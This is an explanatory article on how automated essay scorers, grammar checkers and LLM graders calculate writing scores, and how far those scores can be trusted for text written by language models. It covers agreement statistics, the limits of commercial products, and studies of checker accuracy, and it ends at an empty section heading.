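# Essay scorers and grammar tools as judges of text written by language models

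## What a writing score measures and when it can be trusted

An automated writing grader is a program that returns a quality score for a text. Companies and testing organisations built these programs for human writing, to help students and people at work catch mistakes in their essays and reports, and to help examination boards that have more essays than their raters can read. Researchers and developers now also use them on text from large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. A researcher might run a hundred chatbot essays through a grammar checker or an essay scorer and report the average score as a measure of how well the chatbot writes. Whether the average is a good measure depends on how the program calculates a score and whose writing its makers designed it for.

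### Three kinds of grader

Grammar checkers often produce an error-density score, which relates the number of problems the software flags to the length of the text. The software company Writer scores each category of suggestion, such as clarity, with the published formula 100 × B / (B + S), where B is the word count divided by 75 and S is the number of suggestions. For a 600-word essay, B is 8, so two clarity suggestions give a clarity score of 80. With no suggestions, the score is 100 whatever the essay's content. Grammarly's *What is Performance and how is it calculated?* describes a score with similar inputs, which the company then ranks against other users' documents.

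Automated essay scoring aims instead to predict the score that a trained human rater would give. Developers collect essays that people have already scored, fit a statistical model that links each essay's text to its score, and use the model to score new essays. In a feature-based scorer, specialists choose the measurements, such as error rates and average word length, and a fairly simple equation weighs them. E-rater, the engine that Educational Testing Service (ETS) uses on the GRE, an admissions test for graduate schools, works this way. To build a pretrained neural scorer, developers take a language model such as BERT, which has already learned general patterns of language from a large body of text, and train it further on the scored essays, without hand-picked measurements. Uto (2026), in *Has Automated Essay Scoring Reached Sufficient Accuracy?*, describes this as a standard baseline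 and notes that, where plenty of scored essays exist, such models still tend to beat a chatbot-style model that is only given instructions.

In that last arrangement, the LLM grader, someone gives a large language model the text, usually with a rubric (a description of what each score level requires), and asks for a score. *Validity Arguments for Constructed Response Scoring Using Generative Artificial Intelligence Applications* (Casabianca, McCaffrey and colleagues, 2024) points out that an LLM grader has no explicit connection to human ratings unless its users fine-tune it on some. The paper therefore calls for more evidence before a testing programme relies on one, including a record of the prompt, whose wording can change the output substantially, and studies of whether scores stay stable over time. An LLM grader is also less transparent than a feature-based scorer, because it has billions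 of parameters rather than a list of feature weights that an examiner can read and check against the rubric.

### Construct, reliability and validity

The construct is the quality that people want a score to measure. For writing, this could be a quality such as grammatical accuracy, clarity or strength of argument. A tool that measures one of these well may be a poor measure of the others.

Livingston (2018), in *Test Reliability*, defines reliability as the extent to which scores agree across testing occasions, editions of a test and raters. Lee and Harris (2025), in *Reliability in Educational Measurement*, stress that an investigator first has to decide what would count as repeating the measurement, and that there is no universally correct answer. With an LLM grader, a repetition could be a second run of the same prompt, a run with the rubric reworded, or a run on another company's model.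 Scores might move much more in the last two cases than in the first.

A program that applies fixed rules gives the same text the same score every time. This makes it reliable in the narrowest sense, but consistency doesn't show what the score measures. A grader could add a point to every chatbot essay with perfect consistency, and Lee and Harris note that bias can reduce validity without affecting reliability.

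Validity is the degree to which evidence supports a particular interpretation and use of a score, so it is not a property of the tool itself. Messick argued in *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995) that the meaning of a score and any action based on it need to be valid, and that this meaning depends on the respondents and the setting as well as the test. For example, a teacher may have good evidence for using an error-density score to find students who need help with punctuation. A researcher who uses the same software to rank chatbots by strength of argument can rely on almost none of that evidence, because both the quality being measured and the writers are different.

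One of the two general threats Messick describes is construct underrepresentation, which means that a score leaves out part of what it should measure. An essay might argue for a congestion charge in faultless English but offer no evidence and contradict itself in the third paragraph. An error-density score of 100 may fairly describe the essay's grammar, but it leaves out nearly everything that a measure of its argument should include.

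Construct-irrelevant variance means something outside the construct affects the score. Two students make the same case with the same evidence, but one drops "a" and "the" because her first language has no articles. If her argument score is lower, the missing articles caused the difference. Irrelevant factors can also raise scores. Messick calls this construct-irrelevant easiness and gives the example of a reading test with a passage some candidates already know well. A writer who produces faultless grammar without effort has a comparable advantage on an essay test meant to measure reasoning.

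What counts as irrelevant to a writing score depends on the construct, meaning what the test is intended to measure, and people can reasonably disagree about it. A test of English for learners is partly intended to measure the use of articles such as "a" and "the". In *AI-assisted Writing*, Hao (2026) says many language tests measure grammar, usage and mechanics, but in tasks about argument these are often only indirect indicators of the quality of the ideas.

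### Right order, right level

For essay scorers and LLM graders, the usual evidence is agreement with human raters on the same essays, and the usual statistic is quadratic weighted kappa (QWK). It compares the disagreement between two raters with the disagreement that would arise if someone shuffled one rater's scores and paired them with the other's at random. Disagreement here means the squared gap between two scores, so a two-point gap counts four times as much as a one-point gap. In words, the formula that de Raadt, Warrens and colleagues (2021), in *A Comparison of Reliability Coefficients for Ordinal Rating Scales*, give is:

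QWK = 1 − (average squared gap between the two scores of each essay) ÷ (average squared gap over all pairings of one rater's scores with the other's)

Identical scores give 1. Agreement no better than chance gives 0, and worse than chance gives a negative number. Suppose a human rater and a machine score the same five essays:

| | Essay 1 | Essay 2 | Essay 3 | Essay 4 | Essay 5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
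| Human score | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 3.6 |
| Machine score | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 6 | 4.6 |
| Squared gap | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The average squared gap is 1, which is the numerator of the fraction. The denominator is the average squared gap when each of the five human scores is paired with each of the five machine scores. Those 25 squared gaps add up to 77, an average of 3.08. QWK is therefore 1 − 1/3.08, or about 0.68.

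The Pearson correlation between the two rows, which measures how closely they rise and fall together along a straight line, is exactly 1. So the machine has the order of the essays perfectly right. It has the level wrong on every one of them, by a full point, and never once matches the human score. (Cohen's unweighted kappa, which counts only exact matches, comes out at −0.25.) Uto uses an approximation that separates the two matters:

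QWK ≈ r × 2hm ÷ (h² + m² + d²)

Here r is the correlation, h and m are the standard deviations of the human and machine scores, and d is the difference between their averages. The correlation reflects the order of the scores. The rest of the expression cannot exceed 1, and it shrinks when the machine's average or spread differs from the human one. In the example, h² and m² are both 1.04 and d is 1, which gives 2.08/3.08, the same 0.68.

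*Beyond Holistic Scores* (2026) adopts a conventional scale on which a QWK from 0.60 up to 0.80 is "substantial agreement". A machine that scores every essay one point too high can fall in that range, but whether it does depends on how widely the essays differ in quality. If the human scores are 4, 4, 4, 5, 5 and the machine scores are 5, 5, 5, 6, 6, the correlation is still 1, yet QWK falls to about 0.32. QWK can also be low when the averages match. If the machine had scored the original five essays 4, 5, 2, 3, 4, its average would equal the human average of 3.6, but QWK would be about −0.35 because the order is badly wrong.

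Which of these errors matters depends on how the scores are used. Someone choosing the best of ten drafts from a single model needs the right order and can tolerate a constant error in level. Anyone claiming that a chatbot writes better than students needs the level to be right for both groups. If a grader scores student essays correctly but gives chatbot essays higher scores than qualified human raters give them (score inflation), it can reverse a close comparison between the groups even if it ranks the essays within each group perfectly.

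The choice of statistic often makes little difference. De Raadt and colleagues compared QWK with several correlation coefficients on simulated and real ratings and mostly reached the same conclusions with each. QWK and the Pearson correlation differed little when the two raters' scores had similar averages and spreads. Trained colleagues who share a rubric will often meet that condition, but a machine scoring a kind of writing its makers never planned for may not. *Agreement Between Large Language Models and Human Raters in Essay Scoring* (2025), a research synthesis, also distinguishes association from agreement and uses QWK as its main index. But Albatarni and Elsayed (2026) show in *Quadratic Weighted Kappa Is Not Enough for Evaluating Automated Essay Scoring Models* that QWK can be unstable or misleading, depending on the size of the dataset, the range of the scale and how unevenly the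 essays are spread across the score levels. QWK is also hard to interpret without the two raters' average scores.

Human scores are an imperfect standard because raters tire, misread and make mistakes. Uto simulated 1,000 responses on a scale from 0 to 10 and gave each of two raters random errors with a standard deviation of two points. The raters agreed with each other at a QWK of 0.68. A hypothetical scorer that gave every response its true score reached only 0.89 against the rounded average of the two raters' scores. Averaging removes some of the random error, so a machine can agree with the average better than the raters agree with each other and still be some way from perfect. Random errors tend to cancel out over many essays, though, so they are a poor explanation for a machine that consistently scores essays a full point higher than human raters do.

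### Clean prose as a stand-in for reasoning

Essay scorers use surface features because a computer can measure them easily and because they help predict the quality of human writing. Hao observes that a student who writes with accurate grammar, clear organisation and well-developed paragraphs often reasons well too. This is because someone who reads a lot, has time to revise and cares about the result tends to fix both the punctuation and the argument.

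When developers fit a scorer to human ratings, they give weight to an essay's error rate because it predicts the ratings, even where the raters were focused on the argument. The fitting procedure cannot distinguish a feature that causes a high rating from one that merely accompanies it. This does little harm as long as the new essays come from the same kind of writer as the essays used to fit the scorer.

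Language models learn from an enormous quantity of text and produce grammatical, orderly prose almost by default, even in paragraphs with very little content. Students need practice and care to write this way. If a scorer keeps the weights it learned from human essays, it will give credit for reasoning because the sentences are clean, and Hao expects inflated scores as a result. Hao, who works for the maker of e-rater, does not regard the engine as flawed and says instead that the assumptions behind it have changed. That is reasonable if a scorer's validity depends on how it is used, but it also means that good results on student essays do not show that the engine's scores on chatbot essays are valid.

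Newer models may well argue better than older ones, in which case a high score might be deserved. But if every essay from a model is clean, cleanness still cannot distinguish the strong essays from the weak ones.

The dependence on surface features is harder to inspect in the other trained scorers. Casabianca and colleagues warn that a model with many thousands of parameters is more likely to rely on features unrelated to what the score is meant to measure. Giving an LLM grader a rubric that includes good reasoning does not show that its score depends on reasoning. Casabianca and colleagues want experts to compare the reasons the model gives for its scores with their own annotations.

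### The ceiling effect

Clean text also pushes scores towards the top of the scale, which creates a ceiling effect when scores bunch there and no longer show real differences. Under the formula that Writer publishes, a text with no flags scores 100, the maximum, so a superb essay and one with no substance tie if neither has any flags. Essay scorers can compress differences in a similar way. In *Evaluating AI-Generated Essays with GRE Analytical Writing Assessment*, Zhong, Hao and colleagues (2024) found that e-rater's averages for four language models were within 0.12 points of each other, while the human averages spanned 0.61.

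Bunching also distorts the agreement statistics. In the approximation above, m and QWK both shrink towards zero as the machine scores draw together. A grader that gave every essay a 5 would have a QWK of exactly 0 against any human scores that vary, even if the human average were also 5. Bunching also makes systems harder to compare. Suppose two chatbots both average 99 out of 100 on an error-density score. The tie is good evidence that neither makes many errors of the kind the software flags, but one could still write far better arguments than the other.

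## How Grammarly, QuillBot and similar products compute their scores

Companies that sell writing tools differ widely in how much they disclose about their scores. Writer publishes a complete formula. Grammarly describes the steps behind several scores but omits most of the numbers, and QuillBot lists five factors without explaining how it combines them. A score of 86 could be a mark out of 100, a rank among other users' documents or an estimate of a teacher's grade, so anyone using one of these products to score chatbot text first needs to find out which it is.

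### Writer's formula

Writer computes each category score as 100 × B / (B + S), where B is the word count divided by 75 and S is the number of suggestions in that category. For a 2,000-word text, B is about 26.7, so two suggestions give a score of 93 and ten give 73. Only the rate of suggestions matters, so a text twice as long with twice as many suggestions gets the same score.

Writer's final score is the average of the category scores, rounded. The average can hide a weakness in one category. If there were five categories, the 2,000-word text would still score 95 with ten clarity suggestions and no others.

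Because the formula has only two inputs, it is easy to work out which edits change the score. Suppose the text is a report that starts with ten clarity suggestions:

| What the author does | Words | Clarity suggestions | Clarity score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2,000 | 10 | 73 |
| Corrects eight of the problems | 2,000 | 2 | 93 |
| Dismisses eight of the suggestions | 2,000 | 2 | 93 |
| Adds 1,000 words of flawless padding | 3,000 | 10 | 80 |
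| Swaps a real reference for an invented one of the same length | 2,000 | 10 | 73 |

Writer's *Using suggestions* explains that a user can click a bin icon to ignore a suggestion, and that the score will then rise although the text stays the same. Ignoring a suggestion is reasonable when the user disagrees with it, but it means that two people can get different scores for identical texts.

The invented reference doesn't affect the score because it changes neither the word count nor the number of suggestions. A bad argument can leave the score unchanged for the same reason. If a report correctly says that a trial was "too small to show an effect" and the author changes this to "large enough to show an effect", the conclusion becomes false, but the sentence is still grammatical and has the same number of words. The score would fall only if the software flagged the new wording.

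Some of Writer's categories go beyond grammar and style. Companies can turn on a compliance check, which looks for sensitive information such as bank account numbers, and a plagiarism check, which compares the text with the web. The plagiarism check could therefore flag a paragraph copied from a website, but an invented reference has no original for it to find.

The score also depends on the settings. Writer says it measures how well a text follows the customer's own style guide, and administrators choose the banned terms and how simple the sentences should be. A report full of long sentences could score well at a law firm and badly at a company that writes for children. A researcher who compares chatbots with this score would need to use the same settings for all of them and report those settings.

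### Grammarly's percentile

Grammarly's overall score, which the company also calls the performance score, starts with the word count and the number and types of issues the software finds. Grammarly then compares the document's accuracy with that of other users' documents with matching goals. The score is a percentile, so a 90 means that the document is more accurate than 90% of those documents, not that 90% of its sentences are correct or that it deserves 90 marks out of 100.

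The company has used this kind of comparison for years. Grammarly (2020) described a text score from 1 to 100 that reflected the types of suggestions in a document and how the document compared with others that had similar goals. Neither description gives the weight of each type of issue, the size of the comparison group or how often the company updates that group.

Because Grammarly's score is a percentile, it can change even when the document doesn't. Grammarly does not discuss this, but it follows from the method. Suppose an essay has five issues per 1,000 words and 900 of 1,000 comparable documents have a higher rate, so the essay scores 90. If other users then start drafting with chatbots, and only 600 of the next 1,000 documents have a higher rate, the same essay scores 60. A study that compared a chatbot's scores in 2023 and 2026 could mistake a change in other users' writing for a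 change in the chatbot.

Ties are another problem for clean text. If 300 of the 1,000 comparison documents have no issues, a new document with no issues is better than the other 700, which suggests a score of 70. But Grammarly could also give every such document 100, and it doesn't specify in its description which it does. This may rarely matter for human first drafts, but many chatbot essays could have no issues.

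Percentiles also distort the size of differences. If most documents have between eight and twelve issues per 1,000 words, correcting one or two issues could move a typical document past a large part of the group. The same correction might hardly change the rank of a document with far more or far fewer issues. A ten-point gain therefore doesn't correspond to a fixed number of corrected errors, and it is an even poorer measure of how much better the text is to read.

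### Grammarly's score for developers

Grammarly has a second document score, which other companies' software can request automatically. According to Grammarly's *Writing Score API*, the calculation starts by assuming that the text is 100% correct. The software then generates suggestions in four categories (engagement, correctness, delivery and clarity), weights them, and subtracts the result from 100%. The description does not mention other users' documents, the values of the weights, or whether a long document loses more than a short one with the same rate of errors.

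The sample result in the documentation has an overall score of 0.86, with 0.86 for engagement, 0.89 for correctness, 0.86 for delivery and 0.83 for clarity. The overall score is exactly the average of the other four, although Grammarly does not say it is always calculated that way. An essay with these scores could still have a performance score of 60 or 95 in Grammarly's editor, depending on what other people had written. If a paper reports only "the Grammarly score", readers can't tell whether it means the overall score or the performance score.

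A third possible source of confusion is the weekly "Performance Score" on Grammarly's progress dashboard. It has the same name as the score in the editor, but it tracks a person's writing against their organisation's average, according to Grammarly's *Introducing your writing progress dashboard*.

Grammarly's *Introduction* to its developer tools recommends using them to evaluate documents at scale and set quality thresholds, among other uses. For example, a business could hold back any automatically generated product description that scores below 0.85. This would catch descriptions with many flagged problems, but it would let through a fluent description of a feature the product doesn't have.

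### A score for a whole organisation

For large customers, Grammarly also calculates an Effective Communication Score, which covers the writing of all an organisation's employees. According to Grammarly's *From Words to Value* (2025), the calculation starts with "suggestions remaining", the problems that the software flagged and the writers didn't address. The company counts these per 1,000 words for correctness, clarity, style consistency and brand consistency, and per 100,000 words for inclusivity, where suggestions are rarer. It then turns each of the five rates into a percentile by comparing it with those of other Enterprise users in the same period, and averages the percentiles. All employees count equally, so those who write the most don't dominate the result.

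Grammarly's team considered more than ten ways to measure effective communication before choosing this one. They wanted a measure that customers would find intuitive, that correlated with good outcomes and that they could calculate consistently for every customer. One candidate was time saved, but the team pointed out that writing 12 emails an hour instead of 10 can be a sign of poor communication as well as of higher productivity.

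They also rejected counting the suggestions that users accept. In the company's example, a child and an English professor each write an email. The child receives ten suggestions and accepts them all, while the professor makes no mistakes and receives none, so this count would rank the child's communication above the professor's. Counting the suggestions that remain avoids this problem, but it gives a perfect result to any error-free email, whether from the professor or a chatbot, even if the email doesn't answer the question it was replying to.

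Grammarly acknowledges that the score depends on how well its software identifies problems. It also states that effectiveness improves as mistakes decrease and that its assessment closely matches human evaluation, but gives no figures for either claim. The claim about mistakes is plausible for an organisation whose emails are hard to understand because of errors. It is much less obvious for one whose emails already have few errors, since the remaining problems are more likely to be in their content.

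Grammarly's help page *Introducing the Effective Communication Score* doesn't quite match this account. It says the score is based on how often users accept suggestions and which tones the software detects, which sounds closer to the measure that the team rejected. The two descriptions may be compatible, since accepting more suggestions leaves fewer unresolved, but Grammarly doesn't explain how they are related.

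According to the help page, Grammarly leaves the style and brand categories out of the average if an organisation has set up no style rules or brand tones. A company at the 80th percentile for correctness, the 70th for clarity, the 90th for inclusivity, the 60th for style and the 50th for brand would score 70. Without the last two categories, it would score 80. Grammarly calculates the industry benchmark from other organisations' writing without Grammarly's corrections, so a customer that uses the product is comparing its own corrected writing with uncorrected writing.

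### AI Grader

In August 2025, Grammarly (2025) announced AI Grader, a tool for students that estimates the grade an assignment will receive. The student opens the essay in Grammarly's editor and can add the teacher's rubric and details of the course. Grammarly's *AI Grader user guide* says that without a rubric, the tool does a generic evaluation of argumentation, readability and delivery. The tool returns a predicted grade, along with suggestions for the whole document and for individual paragraphs. The predicted grade changes as the student applies or dismisses the suggestions.

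This covers much more than the number of errors per page. If a rubric gives marks for reasoning, AI Grader could in principle give a lower grade to a badly argued essay with perfect grammar. But the user guide doesn't explain how the tool turns a rubric into a grade or how often its grades match those of teachers. It also doesn't describe any check that references are real. Grammarly's separate Citation Finder tool looks for evidence for and against the claims in a text, but the company does not say that its results affect the predicted grade.

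Grammarly's *Predict your grade with AI Grader* invites students to see how their work is likely to score, but cautions them not to take the estimate as their actual grade. The user guide says that AI Grader is not a "replica" of the professor and that its grade is not "a direct prediction of what grade your professor will assign". The grade is therefore weak evidence of quality for a researcher, since Grammarly itself does not claim that it matches the professor's grade.

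At launch, AI Grader was also meant to account for the individual teacher. Futurism described a company video in which a user entered the instructor's name, institution and class and uploaded a rubric. The software reported that it was looking up the instructor, then predicted a grade of 78 out of 100. In *Grammarly Revisited*, Barker (2025) tried the tool and found that it often judged writing by how much it engaged with the instructor's expertise. If the instructor was an English professor specialising in Russian literature, for example, it might mark down a paper on Shakespeare for not drawing connections to Tolstoy.

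A demonstration by the University at Buffalo had a similar result. The presenter used Grammarly to generate a 500-word essay on clowns in Shakespeare's tragedies and named a colleague who specialises in experiential learning as the instructor. AI Grader suggested adding examples of experiential learning. After the presenter refreshed the prediction, it suggested adding international collaboration, another of the colleague's interests. If following such advice raises the predicted grade, the increase is construct-irrelevant variance, because the essay is no better as an account of Shakespeare's clowns and may well be worse.

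Grammarly may have since changed this feature. In August 2025, it asked students on its product page for information about "your instructor". By September 2026, it was asking for information about "your assignment" instead. The new wording doesn't show whether the tool still looks up teachers.

### QuillBot and other products

QuillBot says its Writing Score combines grammar, fluency, clarity, engagement and delivery. Its help page doesn't give the weights or formula, or say whether the score adjusts for length or compares the text with other users' writing. QuillBot shows readability, tone, sentiment and word count next to the score as separate statistics.

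QuillBot hasn't published the weights of its five score components, and they can decide which of two texts scores higher. With equal weights, a text that scores 98 for grammar and 70 for each of the other four components gets 75.6 overall, while a text that scores 80 for everything gets 80. If grammar makes up 60% of the total and the others 10% each, the first text gets 86.8 and the second still gets 80. Chatbot text often scores much higher for grammar than for the other components, so a comparison between chatbots and people could depend heavily on the weights.

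Two products can also find different problems in the same text. When a TechTarget reviewer checked a 1,853-word document with both, the free version of Grammarly made 38 suggestions and QuillBot made 30. If both companies used Writer's formula and treated all the suggestions as one category, the document would score 39 with Grammarly's count and 45 with QuillBot's. The companies also calculate their actual scores differently. Researchers who average the scores of several products, as some have done for ChatGPT, may be mixing a percentile with marks on unrelated scales.

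Other companies give a little more detail. Copyleaks reports the number of corrections and a score from 0 to 100 in each of four categories: grammar, mechanics, sentence structure and word choice. Sapling's *Writing Quality Checker* gives a score from 1 to 5 and uses two separate methods. A language model measures fluency (how natural and well-formed the text is), and the overall score comes from an AI rubric that covers clarity, coherence, correctness and concision.

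Sapling recommends the tool for scoring "generated content at scale", but says that neither method checks facts or originality. Fluency is often measured by how probable each word is according to a language model, and text from a similar model would tend to score well on that measure. Sapling doesn't disclose whether it calculates its fluency score this way.

### The models underneath

An error count depends on the software that finds the errors, and Grammarly's researchers have published some of their work on such software. *GECToR* (Omelianchuk et al., 2020) trains a model to label each word in a sentence with an edit, such as keep, delete or replace, instead of rewriting the whole sentence. The model can go over a sentence several times, because some errors are easier to correct once others are gone. *CoEdIT* (Raheja et al., 2023) covers a wider range of editing by training language models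 to follow instructions, such as to make a sentence simpler or more formal.

These papers show how a system of this kind can work, but they don't establish which model produces Grammarly's suggestions today. *Superhuman Expands Its Go AI Assistant Across the Whole Suite* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the company has since combined its grammar-correction pipeline into a single model with more than a billion parameters. A new model may flag problems that the old one missed or stop flagging correct text. Either change could alter a text's score even if the text hasn't changed.

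Less is public about the models behind the newer features. Grammarly's maker, which renamed itself Superhuman in October 2025, publishes a list of outside companies that process its customers' data. The list includes Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft's Azure and Baseten as providers of generative AI, but Superhuman doesn't specify which of them, if any, it uses for AI Grader or for a particular score. AI Grader may therefore sometimes use a model from the same family as the chatbot that wrote the essay, and users have no way to check.

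More is public about the models behind CoGrader, a commercial product that grades essays for teachers. Chi writes in its help pages that it grades mainly with OpenAI's GPT models and also uses models from Google and Anthropic. A researcher can at least see when the essays come from a model made by one of the same companies. QuillBot says only that it trains its AI on datasets with information about grammar, spelling, tone, clarity, punctuation and sentence structure. It doesn't say what type of model it uses, who wrote the training texts or whether they included chatbot text.

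### Changes up to late 2026

Grammarly's *What is Superhuman?* says that the new company name left nearly all of the Grammarly product's functions unchanged. The new editor may matter more to anyone collecting scores. Grammarly files its explanation of the performance score under "Grammarly Editor (classic)", which users can still choose, while Grammarly's *Docs* says that AI Grader and other AI tools are in the newer editor. The name "Docs" is easy to confuse, because Superhuman's *Privacy Policy* (2026) also uses it as the new name for Coda, a separate product.

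In June 2026, Superhuman agreed to buy GPTZero, which is best known for its AI-text detector. GPTZero also has a tool that looks for fake citations, invented statistics and false claims. An error-density score doesn't check for these problems, but Superhuman describes the tool as separate and doesn't say that it will affect any writing score. If Superhuman added the tool's results to the performance score, an invented reference could lower a document's rank, and older scores would no longer be comparable with new ones.

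QuillBot seems to have changed less. SoftwareReviews' *QuillBot* still listed it under its parent company, Learneo, in July 2026. Other companies have withdrawn tools. Microsoft retired the Editor extensions for Edge and Chrome in October 2025 and moved their writing assistance into Edge itself. Turnitin removed the e-rater grammar checks it licensed from ETS at the end of 2024 because ETS was ending the service, according to Baylor University's *Turnitin E-rater Sunsetting Announcement* (2024). Researchers can no longer repeat studies that used those checks through Turnitin, even with the original essays.

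## How accurate and repeatable the commercial tools are

The companies publish little about how often their software is right. Most of the evidence comes from independent researchers who ran human writing, usually essays by people learning English, through the products and checked the results by hand. Their studies address whether a checker finds the errors in a text and whether its overall score tracks the quality that human readers see. A checker could be good at finding errors and still score quality badly.

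### Precision and recall

Precision is the share of a checker's flags that mark real errors. Recall is the share of the real errors that the checker flags. If an essay has 20 errors and the checker flags 10 things, 9 of them correctly, its precision is 90% and its recall is 45%.

There is usually a trade-off between the two. Software that flags only the clearest cases makes few false alarms but misses more errors. Ranalli and Yamashita (2022), in *Automated written corrective feedback*, explain that developers favour precision because they think false alarms harm learners more than missed errors do. A common benchmark statistic, F0.5, has this preference built in. With precision P and recall R, the formula is:

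F0.5 = 1.25 × P × R ÷ (0.25 × P + R)

The checker in the example scores 0.75. A checker with the figures reversed, 45% precision and 90% recall, scores 0.50. Weighting precision more heavily is sensible for software that gives advice, but it is less well suited to a quality score, because every missed error makes the text look cleaner than it is.

Ranalli and Yamashita tested the paid version of Grammarly on 68 essays that new international students at an American university had written in a placement test. Two coders judged every flag, and Grammarly's precision was 88%. For four types of error, the researchers also searched the essays themselves and counted how many of the errors Grammarly and Microsoft Word's built-in checker had found:

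| Type of error | Found by Grammarly | Found by Word |
|---|---|---|
| Spelling | 86% | 74% |
| Subject–verb agreement | 67% | 35% |
| Articles | 47% | hardly any |
| Prepositions | 33% | hardly any |

These differences matter for any score based on the number of flags. If one student makes ten spelling errors and another makes ten preposition errors, Grammarly would, at these rates, flag about nine of the first student's errors and about three of the second's, so the second student would seem to write much more accurately. The figure for prepositions is also less certain than the others, because the human annotators at first agreed on only 69% of those errors, against 88% for spelling.

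Other studies found a similar combination of high precision and low recall. *Using Grammar Checkers in an ESL Context* (John and Woll, 2020) tested Grammarly and Virtual Writing Tutor on learners' compositions and on simple sentences the researchers wrote. Both products flagged fewer than half of the errors, with few false alarms. They caught more of the errors in the simple sentences than in the compositions, so a test on made-up sentences can overstate how well a checker works on real writing.

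Crossley, Bradfield and Bustamante (2019), in *Using human judgments to examine the validity of automated grammar*, found even lower recall for a version of the open-source checker LanguageTool that used hand-written rules. In 100 essays by high-school students in Arizona, raters judged 89% of LanguageTool's flags accurate, but it missed 76% of the errors that people had marked. About half of the missed errors were in punctuation.

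The 89% depends on what counts as an error. The people who first marked the essays, without seeing LanguageTool's output, had marked only 57% of what it flagged. Much of the gap came from 185 flags for using straight quotation marks instead of curly ones. The later raters accepted these flags as technically correct but didn't think they would affect a reader.

A single "accuracy" figure can mean either the share of errors a tool finds or the share of its flags that are right. Liberty University, for example, cites a comparison of five grammar checkers in which Grammarly was the most accurate, at 44.4%. That figure fits John and Woll's result if it is the share of errors found, but it contradicts almost all the other evidence if it is the share of flags that were right.

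All these figures also come from particular versions of the tools. Grammarly has since moved to a single large model for grammar correction, and its recall may now be higher.

### What the checkers do well

Grammar checkers usually give students good advice. John and Woll concluded that the feedback was rarely misleading, but they didn't think students could rely on it to find every error. Grammarly was also a large improvement on Word's older checker. In the same essays, Grammarly made 856 flags for the types of error most common among learners, with a precision of 84%, while Word made 81, with a precision of 88%.

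Software can also proofread more thoroughly than people. LanguageTool found 124 errors in the Arizona essays that the expert raters had missed. Other raters agreed that a reader would notice these errors. Of these, 105 were spelling errors, many of them confusions such as "some day" for "someday".

Low recall matters less if the software misses a similar share of the errors in every essay, because the counts can still put the essays in roughly the right order. Although LanguageTool missed three-quarters of the errors, its counts still correlated at −0.51 with human ratings of grammar and mechanics in the Arizona essays, so essays with more flags tended to get lower ratings. The counts could be useful for comparing the grammar of two large groups of student essays.

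### Fewer errors, less accurate flags

Precision depends on the writer as well as the software. Suppose a checker raises two false alarms per 1,000 words, whoever the writer is. If it also correctly flags 38 errors in a learner's 1,000-word essay, its precision is 95%. If it correctly flags the only error in a chatbot's essay of the same length, its precision is 33%.

Studies of human writing suggest that a tool's flags are less accurate on text that it flags less often. Crossley and colleagues also ran LanguageTool on 480 essays from the TOEFL, a test of English for people who want to study at universities abroad. It raised about 15 flags per essay, and 95% of them were accurate. On the essays by the Arizona students, most of whom were native speakers, it raised about ten per essay, and 89% were accurate. For grammar flags alone, accuracy was 80% on the TOEFL essays and 53% on the Arizona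 essays, although the Arizona figure comes from only 64 flags.

Martínez-Carrasco and Chabert (2023), in *Writing on steroids?*, tested Grammarly on 91 formal letters by advanced students of English at a Spanish university. Three experienced teachers checked the 761 flags in its "correctness" category and judged 582 fully right (76%), 57 partly right and 122 wrong. That is about 25 fully correct flags and five false alarms per 1,000 words. The rates for Ranalli and Yamashita's placement essays work out to about 62 and eight. The advanced students made far fewer of the errors that Grammarly can detect, but false alarms didn't fall as steeply. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different versions of Grammarly and somewhat different rules for judging flags.

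Some of Grammarly's false alarms were about people's names, not the quality of the writing. It suggested changing one student's surname from "Daviu" to "David", and changing "Marina de" to "Marinade" in the signature "Marina de Nicasio". It also sometimes flagged one mistake twice. When a student wrote "for avoid", it flagged the preposition and the verb separately, and accepting both corrections produced "to avoiding", which is still wrong.

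If chatbot essays contain very few real errors, a large share of the flags they receive could be false alarms. If two chatbots then differ by two or three flags, the reason might be that one used more unusual names.

Barker tested Grammarly's newer proofreading tool on several kinds of writing and found its suggestions much worse for literary prose than for formal writing. Precision measured on placement essays is therefore a weak guide to the software's precision on a chatbot's short stories.

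### Whether the scores follow human ratings

Raters scored the Arizona essays for both grammar and overall quality, which covered critical thinking, use of evidence and organisation. LanguageTool's error counts correlated at −0.51 with the grammar ratings but at only −0.20 with the quality ratings. Squaring these correlations shows that the counts account for about 26% of the variation in the grammar ratings and 4% of the variation in the quality ratings.

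In the TOEFL essays, error counts correlated much more strongly with overall quality, at −0.53. The TOEFL is a language test whose raters are supposed to consider errors, and learners also vary more in how many errors they make. An error count is therefore a better guide to quality among language learners than among fluent writers, whom chatbots more closely resemble.

Most of the information in the counts came from spelling. In the Arizona essays, misspellings alone correlated with the grammar ratings at −0.51, the same as all the flags together, while the flags that LanguageTool classed as grammar errors correlated at only −0.14. Chatbots rarely misspell words, so an error count for their text includes few of the errors that accounted for nearly all of the correlation in student essays.

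In *Popular AI essay graders often disagree with humans, and each other*, Feathers used the free versions of Grammarly and Writable, a product for teachers, to score 100 student essays that experts had already rated from 1 to 6. The average scores from both products broadly rose with the human ratings, except that essays rated 3 averaged lower on Grammarly than essays rated 2. But essays with the same human rating received a wide range of scores. For example, Grammarly gave scores of 25 and 73 out of 100 to two essays that the experts had rated 2.

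Part of the explanation may be that Feathers couldn't give Grammarly the essay question, so the score couldn't fall when a student failed to answer it. With only 100 essays and no published correlation, the test doesn't measure agreement precisely, but a 48-point gap between two essays with the same rating is unlikely to be a rounding effect.

Iswara, Nugrahani and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Use of Grammarly to Improve Academic Writing*, asked 17 computing students in Jakarta to write one essay without Grammarly and a second with its help. The average Grammarly score rose from 64.0 to 67.8. Three lecturers marked the same essays on the nine-band scale of IELTS, an English test, and their average mark rose only from 6.5 to 6.6. Seven of the students did slightly worse on the second essay. Because the students had revised the second essay with Grammarly's suggestions, its Grammarly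 score was likely to be higher whether or not the essay was better. The study had no comparison group, so even the small rise in the lecturers' marks might have come from practice or an easier question.

The evidence of agreement with human ratings is stronger for Pigai, a Chinese service that had more than 20 million registered users by early 2018. Pigai scores each essay for vocabulary, grammar, organisation and content by comparing it with a large collection of human-scored essays, which makes it closer to an automated essay scorer than to a grammar checker. *The Effects of Teacher Feedback and Automated Feedback* cites earlier studies that found high correlations between Pigai's scores and those of human raters. These results support Pigai's approach for Chinese learners of English, but they don't support scores based on a grammar checker's flags.

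### The same text on another day or in another product

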